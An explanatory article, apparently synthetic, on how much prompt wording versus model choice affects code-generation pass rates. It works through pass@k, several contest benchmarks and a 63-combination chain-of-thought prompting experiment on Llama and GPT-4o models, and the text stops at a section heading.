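# How much prompts and models each affect code-generation pass rates, and how to compare models fairly

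## What a pass rate measures and what the prompt contributes

Large language models can write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary English. Researchers compare models at this task using coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of problems for which a model's program passes all the tests used. Leaderboards list this score next to the model's name, but the model receives each problem in a prompt, along with text that someone has added about what role to play, whether to plan first, or what form the answer should take. Changing that text can change the score, even when the model and the problems stay the same.

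How much the prompt changes a pass rate, compared with switching models, matters to anyone who picks a model from a table of scores. The prompt can matter more than the model for some pairs of models but not for others. People often claim that the prompt can matter more, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

### One problem, from statement to verdict

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, print in full a typical contest problem called Backspace, from the programming contest website Codeforces. A program receives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s one character at a time, but may press the Backspace key in place of any character, which deletes the last character still on the screen. The program must print YES if the result can be t, and NO otherwise. For example, "ababa" can become "ba", by pressing Backspace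 instead of the first and fourth letters, but it cannot become "bb". The problem statement also specifies the input format and limits the total length of the strings to 200,000 characters. The program has two seconds to run.

The harness, the software that runs the evaluation, puts this statement into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model writes its response one token (a unit of text, often part of a word) at a time. It picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same model can therefore answer the same prompt with a correct program once and a wrong one the next time. Each response is called a sample, and most harnesses draw several per problem.

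Every pass rate partly measures how well the model follows a format. A response may contain a paragraph about the problem, a Python program and a remark about speed, and the harness has to extract the program because only that part can run. In *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), a comparison of openly available code models, a script extracts the marked-off code block from each response and keeps the raw text for reference. If a model omits the markers, a harness like this may find nothing to run and count a correct algorithm as a failure.

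There are two natural programs for Backspace. One tries every possible set of letters to replace, which means 32 sets for a string of five letters and far too many to try for a string of 100,000. The other compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves one step back in both. If they differ, it drops two letters from s, because pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter loses that letter and the one before it. Both programs get the short examples in the statement right, but a program counts as correct only if it also passes every hidden test within the time and memory limits. The model never sees these tests, and their strings are much longer, so only the second program passes.

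Test harnesses can misjudge programs. The one used by Li and colleagues ignores differences in case and spacing, and accepts decimals that are very slightly off. But about a quarter of their validation problems seem to have several right answers, and for these the harness accepts only the answer that most human solvers gave, so it can fail a correct program. Weak tests cause the opposite error and let wrong programs pass. When the same researchers took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each, 62% were wrong. After they generated extra tests and dropped poorly tested problems, 4% of accepted programs were wrong, although another 42% were still too slow by the contest's rules. This matters when comparing prompts, because if one prompt leads a model to write slow brute-force programs, weak tests will hide the difference.

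Some evaluators submit programs to the contest site's own judge instead of writing their own tests. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this for three platforms in *ProBench*. *Beyond Pass Rate* does the same with LeetCode, a site for practising interview and contest problems, whose judge returns labels such as Wrong Answer, Compile Error and Time Limit Exceeded. These labels are worth keeping because a prompt that garbles the code and one that leads to a slow algorithm can lower the pass rate by the same amount, and only the labels distinguish the two.

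### From samples to pass@k

With several samples per problem, an evaluator has to decide what to count. The standard measure is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes, averaged over problems. The obvious way to get it is to draw exactly k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number of samples n, count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem

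pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked from the n without putting any back, are all failures.

When n = 10 samples are drawn and c = 3 of them pass, the fraction for k = 1 is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30, the share of samples that passed. For k = 5, there are 21 ways to pick five of the seven failures and 252 ways to pick any five of the ten programs. The fraction is 21/252, or about 0.08, so pass@5 is about 0.92. From k = 8 upward, every pick must include a success, so pass@k is 1.

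Chen and colleagues show that treating the observed success rate as the true one, which here means using 0.30 to get 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, gives scores that are too low on average. The size of this bias depends on n, so two laboratories with different sample counts would not get comparable numbers. Their own formula has no such bias. If each sample passes independently with probability p, then any given set of k samples fails entirely with probability (1−p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of all possible sets of k that failed entirely, so its expected value is also (1−p)^k.

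The choice of k can decide whether a prompt seems to help. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest under one prompt, but solves every problem half the time under another, both prompts give a pass@1 of 50%. At pass@5, the first still gives 50%, while the second gives about 97%. Temperature also matters, because more randomness produces more varied attempts, which helps when only one of many has to work. Chen and colleagues therefore used a low temperature for pass@1 and a high one for pass@100.

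There is also a stricter relative of pass@k. Contests penalise wrong submissions, so Li and colleagues report n@k, the share of problems solved when a system writes k programs but may submit only n of them, which it can choose by running the public examples. (The n here is a number of submissions, not the number of samples in the formula above.)

### Three benchmarks

CodeContests is the dataset Li and colleagues built for AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system. Its test set has 165 Codeforces problems, all published after the training data, with about 200 tests each. Each problem therefore accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the pass rate.

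*TACO*, by a different group (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023), has roughly 26,000 problems, including 1,000 test problems, with labels for difficulty and algorithms. The test problems again average about 200 tests each. Part of the collection comes from older datasets, and about 46% of TACO problems also occur in CodeContests, so agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence than it looks.

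LiveCodeBench is a growing collection of problems from the contest sites LeetCode, Codeforces and AtCoder. In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Jain, Han and colleagues give every problem a release date so that evaluators can use only problems newer than a model's training data. The version they describe has 511 problems, published between May 2023 and May 2024, while *AetherCode* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, lists LiveCodeBench at 1,055. Results reported as "pass@1 on LiveCodeBench" therefore depend on the date window, and their sampling settings also differ. The original evaluation used ten samples at a temperature of 0.2. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a recent reasoning model (a model trained to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it), uses the 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025 and averages pass@1 over eight samples at a temperature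 of 1.0.

### The parts of a prompt

An invented prompt for Backspace could look like this.

| Part | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| System message | You write Python programs for programming contests. |
| Problem text | The full Backspace statement, with its example input and output |
| Reasoning prompt | Before writing any code, restate the task in your own words and explain why the first example gives YES. |
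| Instruction prompt | Divide the program into short functions and give each one a descriptive name. |
| Output format | Read from standard input and print to standard output. Put the whole program in one block between triple backticks. |

The system message is text that the harness sends before everything else, usually to set a role or standing rules. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis et al., 2024) distinguishes reasoning prompts from instruction prompts. A reasoning prompt is a request for text about the problem before any code exists, and an instruction prompt is a request about how to write the code itself. A prompt with neither is a baseline prompt, which consists of the problem statement and the output format, here with a system message in front. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before or with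 its answer, whether or not the prompt includes a request for it.

These categories overlap a little in real prompts. In one reasoning prompt, Zheng and colleagues ask the model for the names and descriptions of helper functions, which are already close to code. In one instruction prompt, they ask for a first solution, an account of its weaknesses, and then a better solution. The response may contain two programs, so the harness needs a rule for which one to test. A harness can also send everything at once or, as Zheng and colleagues do, send the reasoning prompt first and then include the model's answer in a second request for the code.

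The table shows a zero-shot prompt, which gives the task and instructions but no worked examples. The sample input and output in the problem statement do not count as worked examples because they show what a correct program should print, not what its code looks like. A one-shot prompt would add another problem with its solution. Jain and colleagues give zero-shot prompts to models trained to follow instructions and one-shot prompts to base models, which have only learned to continue text and need the example to produce answers in a usable form. This is sensible, but it means that any difference in pass rates between a base model and an instruction-following model on this benchmark may partly reflect the different prompts.

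A baseline prompt can also handicap one model while barely affecting another. The zero-shot prompt for LiveCodeBench includes the sentence "You will NOT return anything except for the program". A contest prompt in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a paper on whether models can predict their own performance, also rules out any explanation outside the code. A model that follows these instructions can reason in its visible answer only in code comments. A reasoning model loses much less because it reasons before the answer starts; *Nemotron-Cascade 2* allows up to 128,000 tokens for this. For a model handicapped by the baseline prompt, an added reasoning prompt may only undo the handicap.

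### What "the prompt matters more" could mean

Most of the evidence on the claim comes from experiments that measure a pass rate for every combination of several models and several prompts. The claim can be read in at least three ways, and the results of a single experiment can support one reading while contradicting the others.

On the range reading, the claim is that scores differ more between the best and worst prompt than between the best and worst model. The gap between prompts is useful to someone with a fixed model because it shows how much a poor prompt could lower the score. It is also easy to inflate by testing many prompts on few models. An evaluator who tries sixty prompts on three models has far more chances to include a terrible prompt than a terrible model.

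On the reversal reading, model A beats model B under one prompt and loses under another. This reading is the relevant one for choosing between two models, regardless of how much the prompt affects either model alone.

The variance reading uses every score in the grid instead of only the highest and lowest. It is true if differences between prompts account for more of the spread in scores than differences between models do. Some of the spread may not come from either one alone, because a prompt may work better with one model than with another.

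The range reading can be true while the reversal and variance readings are false. In an invented example, model A scores 60% and model B scores 50% under each of nine prompts, and a tenth, bad prompt lowers both scores by 15 points. The range is 15 points across prompts and 10 points across models, so the range reading is true. The reversal reading is false because A leads by 10 points under every prompt. The variance reading is also false because the model accounts for 55% of the variance and the prompt for 45%. Each model's average is 5 points from their shared average, so the variance between models is 25. The prompt averages are 55% nine times and 40% once, so the variance between prompts is about 20.

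The answers reverse if the roles are swapped, so that two prompts are 10 points apart and one of ten models scores 15 points below the rest. The variance reading is then true and the range reading is false.

A very small prompt effect can change which model ranks first. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 51% under one prompt and 51% and 50% under another, while a third model scores 20% under both. Changing the prompt moves no score by more than one point, and the third model trails the others by about 30, yet the leader changes. On 165 problems, one point is fewer than two problems, so rerunning the same two prompts might change the leader back.

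## An experiment with 63 prompt combinations on contest problems

The division into reasoning prompts and instruction prompts comes from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, first posted in October 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers, most of them at Meta's FAIR laboratory, wanted to know which requests for chain of thought help models write contest programs. They ran every combination of their prompts on several models, so their results can also be used to compare the effect of changing the prompt with that of changing the model.

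The experiment used six models: Meta's Llama 3.0 with 8 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 or 405 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All six are old, and none is a reasoning model, so any reasoning has to appear in the response itself.

### The prompts and the samples

Zheng and colleagues tested more than 30 prompts on 500 training problems from CodeContests and kept the most promising, which were eight reasoning prompts and six instruction prompts. Either kind can be left out, so there are 9 × 7 = 63 combinations. One is the baseline prompt, 14 add a single prompt, and 48 add one of each kind. Because the researchers had already dropped the weakest candidates, even the worst combination is one that somebody might sensibly use. Carelessly written prompts could lower scores further.

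With one of the reasoning prompts, the model has to restate the problem in bullet points, paying attention to small details. With another, it has to explain how each of the first three example inputs leads to its output. With a third, it has to pick the two labels that best fit the problem from a list of algorithm types. For the Backspace problem, good choices would be "strings" and "two pointers", and the second hints at the fast program, which steps backwards through both strings. The instruction prompts include one to write a comment before every line of code and another to double-check imports, variables and the limits in the problem statement.

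The researchers drew 200 programs per problem from each of the four smaller Llama models under every prompt combination, at a temperature of 1.0. Across the 165 test problems of CodeContests, this comes to about 2.1 million programs per model. They drew fewer samples from Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o to save computing power.

Each reasoning prompt requires an extra call to the model. The researchers count only attempts at a program, so a prompt that produces a long written analysis gets the same number of attempts as one that produces none. In their conference slides, they list not counting tokens as a limitation. A user who pays by the token could skip the analysis and spend the savings on extra attempts with the baseline prompt.

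### Worst and best prompts for four models

The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@100 on CodeContests, in percent.

| Prompt | Llama 3.0 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.0 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1.6 / 12.3 | 3.8 / 22.8 | 3.8 / 23.8 | 16.7 / 48.9 |
| Worst reasoning prompt | 1.4 / 12.9 | 4.0 / 23.4 | 5.7 / 21.8 | 15.6 / 47.4 |
| Worst instruction prompt | 1.4 / 11.3 | 3.7 / 20.9 | 3.4 / 25.1 | 14.9 / 48.4 |
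| Worst combination of both | 1.4 / 11.8 | 2.9 / 21.1 | 5.6 / 21.0 | 13.2 / 43.5 |
| Best reasoning prompt | 1.8 / 15.7 | 4.1 / 25.7 | 7.0 / 30.4 | 15.7 / 52.2 |
| Best instruction prompt | 1.3 / 13.5 | 3.6 / 24.6 | 5.5 / 29.6 | 16.8 / 53.8 |
| Best combination of both | 1.5 / 17.3 | 4.0 / 26.1 | 5.3 / 33.1 | 16.1 / 54.1 |

The "worst" and "best" prompts are those with the lowest and highest pass@100 for each model. Llama 3.0 70B can therefore have a higher pass@1 with its "worst" reasoning prompt (5.7%) than with the baseline (3.8%).

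The claim that the prompt matters more than the model looks strongest for Llama 3.0 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tie at 3.8% with the baseline prompt, so an evaluator who used only that prompt would conclude that the newer model had caught up with an older one almost nine times its size. With their best reasoning prompts, the larger model gains 3.2 points to reach 7.0%, and the smaller one gains 0.3 to reach 4.1%. Each score comes from 33,000 programs, so rerunning a prompt on the same problems should rarely move its score by more than a few tenths of a point. The larger model's gain is far outside that range, but the smaller model's might be luck.

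The claim fails if either of these models is replaced with Llama 3.1 70B. Its lowest pass@1 in the table is 13.2%, while no other model gets above 7.0%. At pass@100, where the table includes each model's best and worst results from the grid, its worst combination scores 43.5%, and the best score of any other model is 33.1%. With the baseline prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scores 12.9 points higher than Llama 3.0 70B at pass@1 and 25.1 points higher at pass@100, although the two have the same number of parameters. The widest gap between prompts for any one model is 12.1 points at pass@100, for Llama 3.0 70B.

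Zheng and colleagues picked the best and worst prompts by their scores on the test problems, without a separate set of problems to confirm the choice. Chance usually raises the highest of 48 scores a little and lowers the lowest, so the gap between best and worst would probably shrink on new problems. This should affect the pass@1 figures less because the researchers selected prompts by pass@100, but both measures come from the same programs.

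The 7.0% and 4.1% show how two models compare when the prompt has been tuned for each, which is useful to a buyer who intends to do the same. They don't isolate the effect of changing the model, because the two models may have had different prompts. Only in the baseline row did all four models certainly get the same prompt. Llama 3.1 70B leads whichever of the tested combinations each model gets, because its worst result is better than every other model's best.

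### A prompt can raise pass@100 and lower pass@1

The best combination for Llama 3.1 70B raised its pass@100 from 48.9% to 54.1% but lowered its pass@1 from 16.7% to 16.1%. Llama 3.0 8B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Most prompts in the experiment lowered scores when the model had only a few attempts, with Llama 3.0 70B the clearest exception. For most of these models, then, the prompts are useful mainly to someone who can test a hundred programs per problem.

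Zheng and colleagues conclude that chain of thought helps large models most. This is true in percentage points. The best prompt combination adds 9.3 and 5.2 points to the pass@100 of the two 70B models, and 5.0 and 3.3 to that of the corresponding 8B models. But the larger models also start from higher scores. Relative to the baseline, both Llama 3.0 models gain about 40%, while the Llama 3.1 models gain 14% (8B) and 11% (70B). By this measure, the gain depends much more on the version of Llama than on the model's size, and the newer version gains less.

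### GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3.1 models

The most striking result for the claim comes from a separate test on CodeContests, which used GPT-4o and the two larger Llama 3.1 models at a temperature of 0.2. Each score is the percentage of problems solved with a single submission. When the model writes three separate programs, the harness uses the public example tests to choose which to submit. In the feedback setting, the model writes up to three programs in a row, receives the example-test failures after each, and submits the last.

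| Setting | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Highest minus lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One program | 17.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 10.8 |
| One program, with chain of thought | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.1 | 0.4 |
| Three separate programs | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 | 5.6 |
| Three separate programs, with chain of thought | 29.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 | 2.9 |
| Up to three programs, with feedback | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 12.3 |
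| Up to three programs, with feedback and chain of thought | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 | 8.6 |

With one program per problem and no added prompt, the best and worst of the three models are 10.8 points apart. With chain of thought the gap is 0.4 points, which is less than one problem out of 165. GPT-4o gains 8.5 points, Llama 3.1 70B gains 2.3, and Llama 3.1 405B loses 2.7. The largest model drops from first place to last, although the scores are too close for last place to mean anything. An evaluator who used only one of these prompts would therefore see either a clear ranking or a three-way tie, depending on which one they chose.

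The cause of the tie is less clear. Zheng and colleagues introduce these scores as the maximum that each model reached with a given kind of prompting, which suggests that they chose a chain-of-thought prompt for each model. The 405B result doesn't fit this explanation well, because the best of many prompts should rarely score 2.7 points lower than using none of them. That could happen if every available prompt hurt this model, or if they selected the prompt based on some other score. If each model did get a prompt chosen for it, the tie doesn't show that the models would score equally with one fixed prompt.

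Someone tuning prompts could also leave out the chain of thought when it lowers a model's score. If we take the better of each model's two scores, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each have 25.5% and Llama 3.1 405B has 27.8%. The largest model is then back in first place by 2.3 points, or about four problems.

It also ranks first in every setting with more than one program. The near-tie applies only to single attempts, and GPT-4o's scores suggest why. Generating three plain programs and using the examples to choose between them raises its score by 10.6 points, more than the reasoning prompt does for a single program. When GPT-4o has three programs to choose from, chain of thought adds only 1.4 points. Much of the prompt's benefit for GPT-4o may therefore have come from preventing failures that running the examples would have caught anyway.

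Temperature also has a large effect. Llama 3.1 70B has a baseline pass@1 of 16.7% in the grid, at a temperature of 1.0, but 23.2% here. This 6.5-point difference is larger than the range of its scores in the table of worst and best prompts (13.2% to 16.8%), so for this model, matching the temperature would have mattered more than matching the prompt.

### Which prompts helped which models

No combination was best for every model and every number of samples. At pass@1, explaining the examples helped the small models, while describing helper functions helped the large ones. At pass@100 these differences mostly disappeared, and the reasoning prompts ranked in a similar order for large and small models.

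Among the instruction prompts, asking the model to double-check imports, variables and limits gave the best pass@1, averaged over the Llama models. From ten samples upward, asking for a weak solution and then a better one did best. Asking for a comment before every line did worst overall. Zheng and colleagues report that asking the model to list intermediate variables and their types often lowered scores, and that this could be considered the worst reasoning prompt for all the models.

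It makes sense that the weaker prompts were about how the program is written. Putting a comment before each line doesn't help a model that has chosen the wrong algorithm, and it's hard to list the variables well before choosing an algorithm. Asking for a second, better solution could at least lead the model to try a different algorithm.

Very small changes in wording cause some of the differences between models. In the setting with feedback, the standard message after a failed attempt ended with "Give it another try." The researchers also tried asking the model to fix the failing test or to analyse the failure first. With a single submission, at a temperature of 1.0, each alternative raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B from 24.1% to 25.2%. They lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 7.0% to 6.7% and 6.6%. These effects are small but opposite, so an evaluator who chose the wording using one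 model would slightly lower the other's score.

More information about a failure didn't reliably help. In a test at a temperature of 0.2, Llama 3.1 70B solved 28.8% of problems when the feedback was only pass or fail, 29.5% when it also included the failed tests, and 26.5% with detailed debugger output. The researchers think these models usually fail on contest problems because they don't know how to solve them, so help with finding bugs has limited use. That would also explain why asking a model to think about the algorithm can help more than asking for tidier code.

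On TACO, the prompt combination that worked best for Llama 3.0 8B also helped Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, without a new search. The best prompt for one model may be a reasonable choice for a related one, even if it isn't the best. This is only weak evidence about models from other companies, and in the grid the Llama models resembled one another more than they resembled GPT-4o.

### Larger gains on harder problems

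TACO's test set has five difficulty levels with 200 problems each. For Llama 3.0 8B, the relative gain from the best combination grew with difficulty. On the hardest level, its pass@100 nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%. That gain of 1.8 points equals fewer than four problems, and the researchers again chose the best of 63 combinations after seeing the scores.

A second result avoids that problem because the researchers chose the prompts on CodeContests and then used them on TACO, although the two benchmarks overlap. They let Llama 3.1 70B make up to three attempts at each problem, with feedback, and submit one solution.

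| TACO level | Without added prompts (%) | With added prompts (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 31.6 | 32.3 | 0.7 | 2% |
| Medium | 14.2 | 15.0 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Medium-hard | 9.5 | 10.8 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Hard | 4.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 32% |
| Very hard | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 44% |

The relative gain rises steadily with difficulty, mostly because the baseline falls. The gain in points barely changes from the easiest level to the hardest. The difference between levels is clearer with 300 programs and 100 submissions per problem, where the score falls slightly on easy problems, from 60.2% to 59.8%, and rises on very hard ones, from 9.0% to 11.8%.

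The method, called CoT-retry (CoT is short for chain of thought), makes this pattern more likely. The model first tries the problem with no added prompt. If its program fails the public tests, the second request includes guidelines about correctness and running time. If that attempt also fails, the third includes a request for a naive solution and an explanation of how to improve it. A model that solves an easy problem on the first try never sees these prompts, so they can't affect its result.

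The choice of benchmark therefore affects how important prompts appear. A one-point gain can be a large fraction of a model's score on very hard problems, but it would hardly be noticeable on easy ones.

### Extra reasoning steps and brute-force plans

Zheng and colleagues prompted models to take up to three reasoning steps before writing the code, such as restating the problem, explaining the examples and describing the helper functions. The first step gave most of the benefit, and scores levelled off or fell when more were added.

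The losses were larger for the stronger model. With one reasoning prompt and one instruction prompt, up to three attempts and a single submission, Llama 3.1 70B solved 24.5% of the CodeContests problems. A second reasoning prompt lowered its pass rate by 2.0 points, and a second instruction prompt lowered it by 4.0. For Llama 3.0 70B, which started at 11.2%, the same changes lowered the rate by 0.4 and 0.1 points.

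The experiment doesn't isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is that each answer becomes part of the next request, so a mistake in an early step can lead to errors in all the later ones. Added prompts can also do more harm to a strong model, because it already solves many problems without them. The results of CoT-retry, which adds prompts only after a failure, fit this second explanation. In the same setting, it gave Llama 3.1 70B a score of 27.7%, which is 3.2 points more than using both prompts from the start and 3.6 points more than using no added prompts, so prompting from the start barely helped.

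The researchers identify two ways an added prompt makes a model fail. Either the model doesn't follow the prompt, or it follows the prompt but comes up with a bad plan, usually a brute-force one that exceeds the time limit. They show three failures by Llama 3.1 8B on problems it could solve without the added prompts.

In the first, the task is to divide one-minute, two-minute and three-minute songs between two concerts so that the concerts differ as little as possible in length. If there is at least one song of each kind, the answer is 0 when the total number of minutes is even and 1 when it is odd, so the program needs only a line of arithmetic. The model wrote a program that lists every way to divide the songs. With 1,000 songs of each kind, the list would have about a billion entries. After the code, the model wrote that the running time grows with the cube of the number of songs and mentioned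 better methods, but wrote that the inputs were small enough for the naive program.

In the second failure, the prompt asked for a weak solution and a better one. The model wrote a program, listed its weaknesses, and then rewrote the same algorithm with the code divided differently between functions, describing the result as more efficient. In the third, the model listed the variables it would need, with their types and purposes, and then wrote a program that left most of them out.

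These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often each kind of failure occurs. They do suggest how asking for a weak solution could be the best instruction prompt at pass@100 but not at pass@1. The request may produce brute-force programs in some samples and, in others, algorithms that the model would rarely have tried. The brute-force programs would lower the chance that a single sample works, but with a hundred samples, one success from a rarely tried algorithm is enough to solve the problem.

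### Choosing the best prompt for each problem

The best combination for a whole benchmark is a compromise, since a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt with another. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much better the models would do with the best of the 63 combinations for each problem. They chose these combinations after the fact, by pass@100 on the test set, and used the same choices for pass@1.

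| Model | Pass@1, one combination for the whole benchmark (%) | Pass@1, best combination for each problem (%) | Pass@100, one combination for the whole benchmark (%) | Pass@100, best combination for each problem (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 17.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.0 | 5.3 | 26.1 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 5.3 | 8.3 | 33.1 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 18.3 | 54.1 | 63.1 |

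The gains at pass@100 range from 5.3 points for Llama 3.0 8B to 15.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers present these figures as an upper bound and warn against comparing them with the scores of real methods, because nobody can know in advance which prompt will work on a new problem.

The bound is probably loose, because the best of 63 results is partly due to luck. If each program a model writes for some problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, whatever the prompt, its true pass@100 is about 10% under every prompt. With 200 programs per prompt, most prompts would produce no correct programs, but there is about a two in three chance that at least one of the 63 would produce two or more. Two correct programs in 200 give an estimated pass@100 of 75%, so picking the best prompt for this problem would show a large improvement even though all the prompts were equally good. Llama 3.1 8B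 had the largest gain at pass@100 but gained only 1.3 points at pass@1, so much of its improvement may come from rarely solved problems like this one.

Even with the best prompt chosen for each problem, no other model matches Llama 3.1 70B. The closest, Llama 3.0 70B, reaches a pass@100 of 42.4% this way, while Llama 3.1 70B reaches 43.5% using its single worst prompt combination on every problem.

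## Why responses of similar length differ in accuracy

Asking for reasoning raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests far more than Llama 3.1 70B's. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote more in response. Zheng and colleagues took text outside the code as a sign of reasoning and expected prompts that produced more of it to lead to higher pass rates.

The results didn't fit this idea. Given the same reasoning prompt, alone or combined with an instruction prompt, both models wrote about the same amount of non-code text, but their pass rates differed.

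The researchers write about numbers of tokens but plot the non-code fraction, the share of a response that the harness does not extract as code. A response with 200 tokens of text and 200 of code has a non-code fraction of 0.5, and so does one with 1,000 of each. A token count would distinguish the two, because it measures how much a model wrote and so how much room it had to work through the problem. Similar fractions are good evidence that two models answered in a similar form, but weaker evidence that they wrote similar amounts. Neither measure shows where the text appeared, so a paragraph after the program counts as much as a plan before it, even though only the plan could have helped the model write the program.

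Models from different companies can write responses of similar length when given the same prompt, at least when they aren't reasoning models. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) tested several models on 944 problems using one standard prompt format. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.3 wrote comparable numbers of tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more.

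### One form, two plans

Suppose a prompt asks for a restatement of the problem, a list of edge cases, a plan and then the program. Most models trained to follow instructions will write these four parts in that order. A restatement usually takes a few sentences and a plan takes a few steps, so the prompt determines much of the response's layout and length. But it doesn't supply the algorithm, which depends on what the model has learnt about similar problems, and partly on luck. The model predicts the code from text that includes the plan, so the program usually follows the plan, even a bad one.

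In an invented problem, a program receives up to 200,000 whole numbers and a target. It has two seconds to print YES if any two of the numbers add up to the target, and NO otherwise. Two models might write these plans:

| Model | Plan | Work for 200,000 numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Keep the numbers in a list. For each number, look through all later numbers for one that completes the target. If one exists, print YES; otherwise print NO. | Up to 20 billion pairs |
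| B | Keep earlier numbers in a set. For each number, check whether the set holds the one that completes the target. If it does, print YES; otherwise print NO. | Up to 200,000 look-ups |

Each plan has 28 words, and both would eventually give the right answer. But Python would take minutes to go through 20 billion pairs, so only model B's program passes the large tests. The rest of the two responses could be almost identical.

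A model can also write a good plan and then get the code wrong. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) prints two responses by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to a scheduling problem in which the program must always choose the shortest waiting task. The plan in one response sorts all the tasks by duration and ignores their start times, so it can't work in general. The other response answers a version of the prompt with irregular capital letters. Its plan is better because it keeps track of the time and considers only tasks whose start time has arrived, but the printed code never removes a finished task from the list, so its loop never ends. The capital letters may not have caused the change of plan, because a model can write different plans for the same prompt.

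### How much information a plan adds

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, describe the value of a chain of thought as the information it gives about the correct program:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

Here X is the problem, C is the chain of thought and Y is the correct program. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the program given only the problem, and H(Y | X, C) is the uncertainty that remains after also reading the chain of thought. If four programs seem equally likely at first, the uncertainty is two bits. A chain of thought that rules out two of them leaves one bit, so it has added one bit of information.

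Jin and colleagues also give an upper limit of L × log₂V bits on the information a chain of thought can carry, where L is its length in tokens and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, this is almost 17 bits per token, so even a 28-word plan could carry several hundred bits. Choosing between the two plans in the table takes only one bit. A short plan therefore has plenty of room for the information that matters, which even a long plan may lack.

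The formula can't represent the harm that bad reasoning does, because the added information can't be negative on average. An ideal reader would ignore a bad plan, but a model may follow it. A plan that a model writes for itself may make the answer easier to work out, but strictly speaking it adds no information, because it contains nothing from outside the problem and the model. Jin and colleagues call their analysis conceptual. They never measure the added information and use pass rates and token counts as stand-ins.

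Their experiment used six models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 or 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-Coder with 30 or 480 billion, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5. The six Python benchmarks consist mostly of short functions, which are easier than contest problems. In one condition, the tested model got only the problem, and in another, "Let's think step by step" was added. In the other three, a different model wrote the reasoning, and the tested model had to turn it into code. The pass rates below are averages of the scores for each model and benchmark.

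| Condition | Author of the reasoning | Tokens of reasoning | Average pass rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem alone | None | None | 53.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | The tested model | Not given | 52.0 |
| Plan divided into subtasks | GPT-5-Mini | 200–700 | 57.7 |
| Plan in a fixed template | GPT-5-Mini | 200–700 | 56.6 |
| Long reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 2,000–7,000 | 58.5 |

Jin and colleagues report averages of 52.03% with "Let's think step by step" and 54.10% without it. This gap is slightly too wide because their results table swaps the two averages for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Qwen model, which each gained about one point from the added sentence. The other four models lost accuracy. Almost half of the overall loss comes from BigCodeBench, where both Qwen3 models fell from 31.8% to 14.2%. Jin and colleagues blame faulty reasoning, which they found when they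 read some responses. But such a large drop, to the same score for both models, might also come from a problem extracting the code.

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was roughly ten times as long as GPT-5-Mini's plans, but it led to scores only 0.8 points higher than the better kind of plan did. Weaker models benefited most from this reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 45.7% to 58.4% with it, while GPT-5 rose from 59.8% to 61.3%. Some of these gains come from a stronger model solving the hard part of the problem, so they don't show how well a weak model could do with its own plan.

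Which model writes a plan affects accuracy even when the template stays the same. In a test with 12 programming languages, Jin and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model write plans in the same format. The tested models scored about 7.5 points higher with GPT-5-Mini's plans. Those plans were also longer, averaging 380 tokens against 150, so the comparison doesn't separate quality from length. But the tested models scored almost three points lower with the shorter plans than with no plan, which suggests that extra text doesn't help in itself.

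Models can also get different results from the same plan. Jin and colleagues gave identical plans to a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and found 174 cases in which only one of the two wrote a correct program. The larger model succeeded in 117 and the smaller in 57. Most of the errors involved data types, list positions or edge cases. In another 37 cases the code didn't match the reasoning, as when a program used a mathematical function without importing its module.

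### Does post-training decide which prompts work?

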